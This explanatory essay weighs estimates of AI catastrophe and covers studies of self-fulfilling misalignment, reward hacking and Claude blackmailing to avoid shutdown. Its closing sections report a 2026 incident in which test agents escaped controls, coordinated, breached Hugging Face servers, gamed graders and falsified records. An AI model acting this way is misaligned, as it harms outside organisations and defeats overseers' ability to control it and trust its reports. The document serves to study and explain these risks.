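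Cappelen and colleagues mainly conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% confident of a plateau must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work, or the total will exceed 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the number of layers is a modelling decision. If humanity also had an even chance of recovering after the other four layers failed, every risk estimate in the paper would halve. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a reason to take such a layer seriously. They point out that people live in many different places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other survival stories but leave the reader to add them.

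Multiplying also exaggerates some disagreements. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working puts the risk of destruction at 66%, while an optimist who gives each layer 90% puts it at 1 in 10,000. The pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, but their probabilities of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three. The paper mistakenly claims that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely.

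### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide governments. They considered three possible bases for an estimate. The first is the frequency of similar past events, which insurers use, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is a theory like the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, but a good record on elections or wars does not show that a forecaster can judge an event of this kind. In a passage that Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They add that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons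 they can examine, which a stranger's hunch does not provide. They think governments should prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

Shendruk cites a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. In nearly every group of participants, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%, and the highest group median was 4.75%. She argues that averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments.

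Some of this criticism goes too far. Shendruk notes that religious predictions of the end have always been wrong, but nobody would have survived to record a correct one. She also says studies show that experts guess no better than anyone else, whereas the paper she quotes says only that AI researchers do not seem to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions it asked. Khlaaf is right that no outcome could refute a 10% forecast of extinction. But the same forecasters also make predictions that can be checked within a few years, such as whether the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the probability of that at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Someone who does badly on these questions deserves less attention on extinction, though doing well would be only weak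 evidence that their extinction forecast is sound.

The most important reply is that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to estimate. Suppose that some safety measures would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Even if a life is valued at only $1 million, the measures are worth their cost if the risk is above about 1 in 8,000. Nearly all published estimates are far above that, so the decision doesn't depend on which of them is right. Suppose instead that a ten-year halt to AI research would halve the risk, but would also delay medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives a year. The halt would then lead to 100 million deaths and be worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and serious forecasters have given estimates both above and below that figure.

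Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore much stronger against expensive policies than against cheap ones. They could still object that "cut the risk by a tenth" is a hunch, and that with billions of lives at stake this kind of arithmetic can justify almost any expense. That is a good reason to ask how a measure would work before calculating its value. Sienicki and Sienicki, who decline to give a probability of extinction, do something similar by tracing each route from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe and asking which barrier could stop it. They warn that evidence for one step on a route does not support the whole route. An official with a limited budget would still have to decide which barriers to pay for, which requires at least a rough ranking of the routes.

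### How far people chose the pace in 2026

A forecaster who gives a race a 50% probability is predicting how companies and governments will behave, and their actions in 2026 provided unusually good evidence about this. Some forecasters avoid predicting this behaviour. The AI Futures Project, a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has forecast how AI would progress if companies moved as fast as they feasibly could. Such a forecast would not be wrong if companies slowed down, but a reader who treats it as a prediction of what will happen is assuming that they won't.

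In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after one of its agents bypassed limits on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model.

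These pauses show that a company can stop without a law, a treaty or the consent of its rivals. But they all came after accidents, and the completed ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, between its August and September pauses. These events are better evidence that companies respond to warnings than that they will give up a lead.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half, thought this was too little. According to SMARTmania, he said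 that companies exaggerate how far this is a coordination problem and that they could simply stop.

Irving's criticism is similar to Nielsen's, since a company that blames the race for its speed is treating its own decision as somebody else's. The pauses support his view that a company can stop. They don't show whether one company stopping alone would make the world much safer, because its competitors might carry on and take the lead. The Russian newspaper Kommersant points out that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down together could look like collusion under American antitrust law.

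Governments could remove that obstacle, but the US president declined to slow the industry down. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His government had already shown that it could act quickly. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Public opinion was not forcing him to refuse either. In a mid-September poll for Politico, which Kommersant reported, 48% of Americans wanted to pause advanced AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. In another poll, which NDTV cites, 65% said American companies should pace their work even if China did not agree to do the same. The race continued partly because Trump chose not to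 restrain it, although he could have, and he or a successor could choose differently.

The forecaster with the three futures can use these events to revise her weights. Suppose she thinks that the pauses and the calls for restraint had a 60% chance of happening in a world heading for a coordinated slowdown, 50% in one heading for strict rules and 20% in one heading for an unrestrained race. For the president's refusal, she puts the chances at 20%, 40% and 80%. The results, rounded, are:

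| | At the start of 2026 | After the pauses and calls | After the refusal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | 20% | 32% | 15% |
| Strict safety rules | 30% | 41% | 37% |
| Unrestrained race | 50% | 27% | 49% |
| Overall risk | 18.6% | 13.1% | 18.7% |

Her total is almost unchanged, so anyone who hears only the total would miss what she has learned. She now thinks strict rules are more likely and a coordinated slowdown less likely, and she has seen that one politician's decision can move her estimate by more than five points. The attack on Hugging Face might also change her view of the risk within each future. If it persuades her that strict rules would leave a 15% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, her total rises to about 20.6%.

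## Whether AI safety efforts can raise the risk

The forecaster with the three futures assumed that safety work reduces risk, since she put the risk under strict safety rules at a third of the risk in an unrestrained race. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety work could instead increase the risk. They compare AI with a rock climber who is sure to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with the chalk she will climb higher, and the fall may kill her. A friend who is certain that she will fall should therefore not give her the chalk.

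The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to go.
3. Safety measures increase the power we expect AI to have at its first failure, because they postpone it.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we should not do it.

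The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to name the premise they reject. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments or locking front doors, because neither makes scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time.

### Three replies and their answers

Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. First, every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, such as regulators, programmers and off switches. Second, each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last, much as hitting the centre of a bullseye is harder than hitting the bullseye, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Third, even if AI strengthens the safeguards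 and the threats equally, the balance between them will fluctuate. One short period in which the threats are stronger is enough for a disaster, and the later the disaster comes, the worse it will be.

Other critics reject the second premise and propose to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, but they think the same obstacles apply and that repairing harm is usually harder than doing it. They add that such measures could make the timing of failures less predictable, which would raise the expected harm if harm grows faster than power. If harm is the square of power, for example, a failure at level 3 does 9 units of harm, while a failure equally likely to come at level 1 or level 5 does 13 on average. They concede that some measures both prevent and limit harm, as handles fixed to the rock would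 help the climber up and give her something to grab if she fell.

Cappelen and colleagues call a third group holists. Holists accept that safety efforts make the first failure worse, but they want to count all the other consequences too. Some say that people would learn more from a bigger failure. The three philosophers reply that if safety efforts are a mistake in one round of AI development, they are a mistake in every later round too, though they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough failure would end AI development for good. Other holists say that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final disaster, which the philosophers consider too speculative to rely on.

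The best holist reply is an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the later attacks on humanity may not be certain, and that an early disaster could make people more careful. In the example, losing the village would save lives on average if it raised the town's chance of survival by more than about 7 percentage points. An early AI disaster could also save lives on average, but whether it would depends on how people react to accidents, which cannot be determined from the four premises.

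### How much depends on certain failure

Suppose again that harm is the square of power, and that a safety measure moves the first failure from level 2 to level 5. Failure is certain without the measure and does 4 units of harm. A failure at level 5 does 25 units, so if failure is still certain, the measure increases harm about sixfold. If the measure might also prevent failure entirely, it reduces expected harm when the probability of failure is below 4/25, or 16%. The threshold would be 40% if harm rose in proportion to power, and about 6% if it rose with the cube.

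These are demanding targets, and the argument should worry anyone who thinks safety work could cut the risk only from 100% to 50%. But few forecasters start from 100%. If the probability of failure at level 2 were only 30%, the measure would have to bring the probability of failure at level 5 below about 5%.

The best reason to treat failure as certain is that fallible people will always leave some yearly risk, and any fixed yearly risk eventually leads to failure. But as with nuclear war, the size of the yearly risk matters. Suppose safety work cuts the yearly chance of failure from 10% to 0.1%. The average wait for a failure rises from 10 years to 1,000, by which time AI will presumably be far more powerful and a failure larger. Someone who judges only by the size of the first failure would have to say that the safety work made things worse, even though some forty generations would live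 in the meantime.

The argument also holds only if the first failure stops AI development, as a broken ankle stops a climber. AI companies might instead repair the system and continue. If AI failed at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, the total harm would be 54, compared with 25 if safety work prevented all but the last failure.

The friend below has a third option, to persuade the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible conclusion, and their argument supports stopping better than it supports building AI without safeguards. They also allow for a critic who denies that anyone can assign probabilities to such events. That critic can't accept the first premise, because certainty is itself a probability, but she also can't claim that safety work lowers the expected harm.

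### Alignment as a selling point

The third premise is partly a factual claim, and Michael Nielsen makes the most detailed case for it in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that alignment work makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed the method in the 2010s, largely out of concern for safety. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but the method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success attracted enormous investment to the race for superintelligence.

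Nielsen thinks control is only part of the problem, so faster progress matters even if the systems are aligned. He calls it an "AI control fallacy" to assume that people who control a superintelligence are safe from it. An AI with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases also has the knowledge to cause them, and other developers can use the same methods to build systems without its restrictions. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction, or something as bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes to be wrong.

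Christiano defended his work in a 2023 essay, arguing that other methods would soon have made chatbots useful anyway, and that holding his back would have hidden what the models could do and made later change more abrupt. The first point is hard to test, but it limits how much any one technique can be blamed. In 2026, OpenAI held back its most capable models after its agents misbehaved, which supports Nielsen on the link between alignment and speed. Had the agents behaved better, OpenAI would have had less reason to slow down.

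The safety gained may still outweigh the harm from the faster pace. Suppose alignment work cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 10% to 6%, but leaves governments less time to prepare for people who misuse AI. The work is harmful overall only if the risk from misuse rises by more than about four percentage points. Nielsen gives no such figures, and he does not want developers to stop trying to control AI. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society, including its governments and its defences against new weapons. Most of his objection does not apply to work that strengthens the rest of society, though he admits that he cannot see a complete plan.

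### Laboratories founded for the sake of safety

Several of the companies in the race began partly as attempts to make AI safe. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said the following year that he ranked AI as the number one risk for the century. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, many of them worried about safety, founded Anthropic.

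After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed to release a competitor. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate it. Altman said Yudkowsky had gotten people interested in AI and helped DeepMind find funding.

It is harder to say what would have happened without these companies. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot of its own before ChatGPT came out. Someone else would probably have started the race, perhaps a year or two later. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one within months. Anthropic's restraint therefore achieved little by itself, but its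 founders could fairly argue that staying out of the industry would also have achieved little.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a founder doesn't start her AI laboratory. If she does, she has a 30% chance of being first to build superintelligence, and her care would halve the risk in that case. If competition raises everybody's risk to x, the overall risk is 0.3 × x/2 + 0.7x, or 0.85x. Founding the laboratory lowers the risk only if x is below about 11.8%, meaning that competition adds less than two percentage points. Founders are also likely to overestimate how much more careful they would be than their rivals.

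### Threats to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that countries deter one another from racing for dominance. A country that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and, if that failed, possibly by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this position.

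Critics at the research organisation RAND, among others, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see, whereas this policy is a threat to strike first at research whose progress outsiders have to guess. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that spies recognise 90% of such bids but also mistake 10% of harmless projects for them. About two-thirds of the projects they report would then be harmless. A country whose data centres were sabotaged might retaliate, and the sabotage would then have started the kind of preventive war that Bismarck warned against.

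Past attacks on nuclear programmes support both sides. A computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war, but Israel's air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 began one that lasted twelve days. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons work in secret. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate some of the danger and want governments to agree in advance which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. Inspections would help most, because they would leave rivals less to guess about, but rivals who trusted each other enough to allow them might also agree on limits without threats of sabotage.

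### Pauses followed by a jump

A pause in AI development could also backfire. While companies are not training larger models, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, a company could use all of these improvements at once and skip several stages that would have shown people what was coming.

The size of the jump depends on whether companies keep buying chips during the pause. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing four to five times a year. If companies kept buying chips at that pace through a two-year pause, they could then train a model with at least 16 times the computing power of the last one. If they stopped buying chips too, and the only change was that a dollar bought 40% more computing power each year, the next model could use about twice as much as the last. A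 government that fears a jump can therefore restrict the stockpiling of chips as well as training.

Even the larger jump would only bring AI back to the level it would have reached without a pause. People would have had two more years to prepare for systems of that power, but no experience with the models in between. Whether that helps depends on how much they learn from preparing and how much they would have learned from using those models. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had leapt forward after a delay and found no clear example, which is mild evidence against a large jump. The training pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to test whether a pause leads to one.

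### Whether warnings teach AI to misbehave

A published forecast can change what people do, and it may now also change what AI systems do. During pretraining, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including science fiction about murderous machines and research papers about how AI might deceive its makers. If a model learns from this text that AI systems misbehave, it may misbehave when someone uses it as an AI system. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner of DeepMind, who studies it, said that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical" but that the mechanism was probably real.

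Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the most direct test. They compared four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, that differed only in what they read about AI. The first read ordinary internet text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth read the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, but not the questions drawn from a textbook. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

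| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The 51% figure is about how often a model would choose the bad action by guessing, and the bad documents made no difference to the textbook questions. The fall from 45% to 31% is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, although the filter removed favourable descriptions along with unfavourable ones.

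Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After such training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI still chose badly less often than the model that had read ordinary text (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The model that had read about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

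Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing what the user wants. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents that said Claude never cheats lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception, but left slight increases in milder forms.

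OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a partial repeat of the test by Tice and colleagues on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy of the model read 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, another read as many about AI behaving badly, and a third read neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On questions like those in the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. In conversations, the two that had read about AI scored about equally and at least as well as the third. When the copies worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, their results did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for human welfare, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did best.

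Anthropic had more success with different material. In 2025 it had found that Claude and other models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude's safety training had not covered such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. They reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI systems. Anthropic researchers quoted in The Next Web (2026) believe the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiment is weaker evidence for that explanation than for the remedy, because the new training could reduce blackmail even if such text had not caused it.

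#### Whether writers should keep quiet

The AI Futures Project has been told to stop publishing scenarios like its *AI 2027*, in which machines turn against their makers. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that later training shapes a model's behaviour far more than pretraining does, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". Results from Tice and colleagues support the second point. They added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on badly behaved AI, equivalent to some 385,000 essays of 10,000 words each, and the rate of bad choices rose by at most six percentage points. If every essay contributed equally, one would add about a sixty-thousandth of a percentage point. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that an account of how a particular named model misbehaves could have more influence on that model's successors.

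The first point is less certain because Kutasov and colleagues found that pretraining still matters in situations that later training does not cover, and a catastrophe might well begin in one. But developers can filter the pretraining data or add better examples without asking anyone to stop writing. If worried people stayed silent, governments would lose warnings that might lead them to act, and the training data would barely change.

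### Tests that reached real organisations

Companies test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. In July 2026 such tests caused real attacks. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its agents could attack software with known flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran with reduced safeguards, escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

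OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and looked for ways to fool the program that marked their work. METR thinks the agents broke in mainly to learn how the marking worked, whereas The Decoder had earlier reported that they did so to steal the answers. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the activity records METR examined.

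The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords or similar credentials and some internal data. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, which many other organisations download.

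OpenAI was slow to discover that its agents were responsible for the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was still unaware of its role and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI has since admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

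Other companies had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst.

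None of this was close to a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, whereas the failures that Cappelen and colleagues discuss kill at least 10,000 people. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended on 12 July. To kill many people, they would have needed a more dangerous aim, a way to keep running after the test, and access to systems on which lives depend. The investigators found no evidence of such a plan, but they spent only six days at OpenAI, used AI tools that were often unreliable to read most of the records, and did not examine the earlier incidents in training.

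We still learn more from the attack than from a near miss in which the safeguards worked. Agents now seem more likely to cooperate on a large scale and to try to hide what they are doing. A company also failed to notice its own agents attacking someone else, so anyone who had assumed that developers would quickly spot such behaviour should raise their estimate of the risk.

The tests caused these break-ins, since the agents were trying to pass them, but the models' abilities and their willingness to cheat came from training. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. That figure comes from the company and does not cover a model that someone has stolen or stripped of its restrictions, which is one reason to test models without those restrictions.

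Abandoning such tests would leave developers and governments ignorant of what the models can do. OpenAI could instead have run the same test with stronger isolation and closer monitoring. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards already in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI could have used those safeguards to monitor the agents and alert staff without limiting what the models tried to do.
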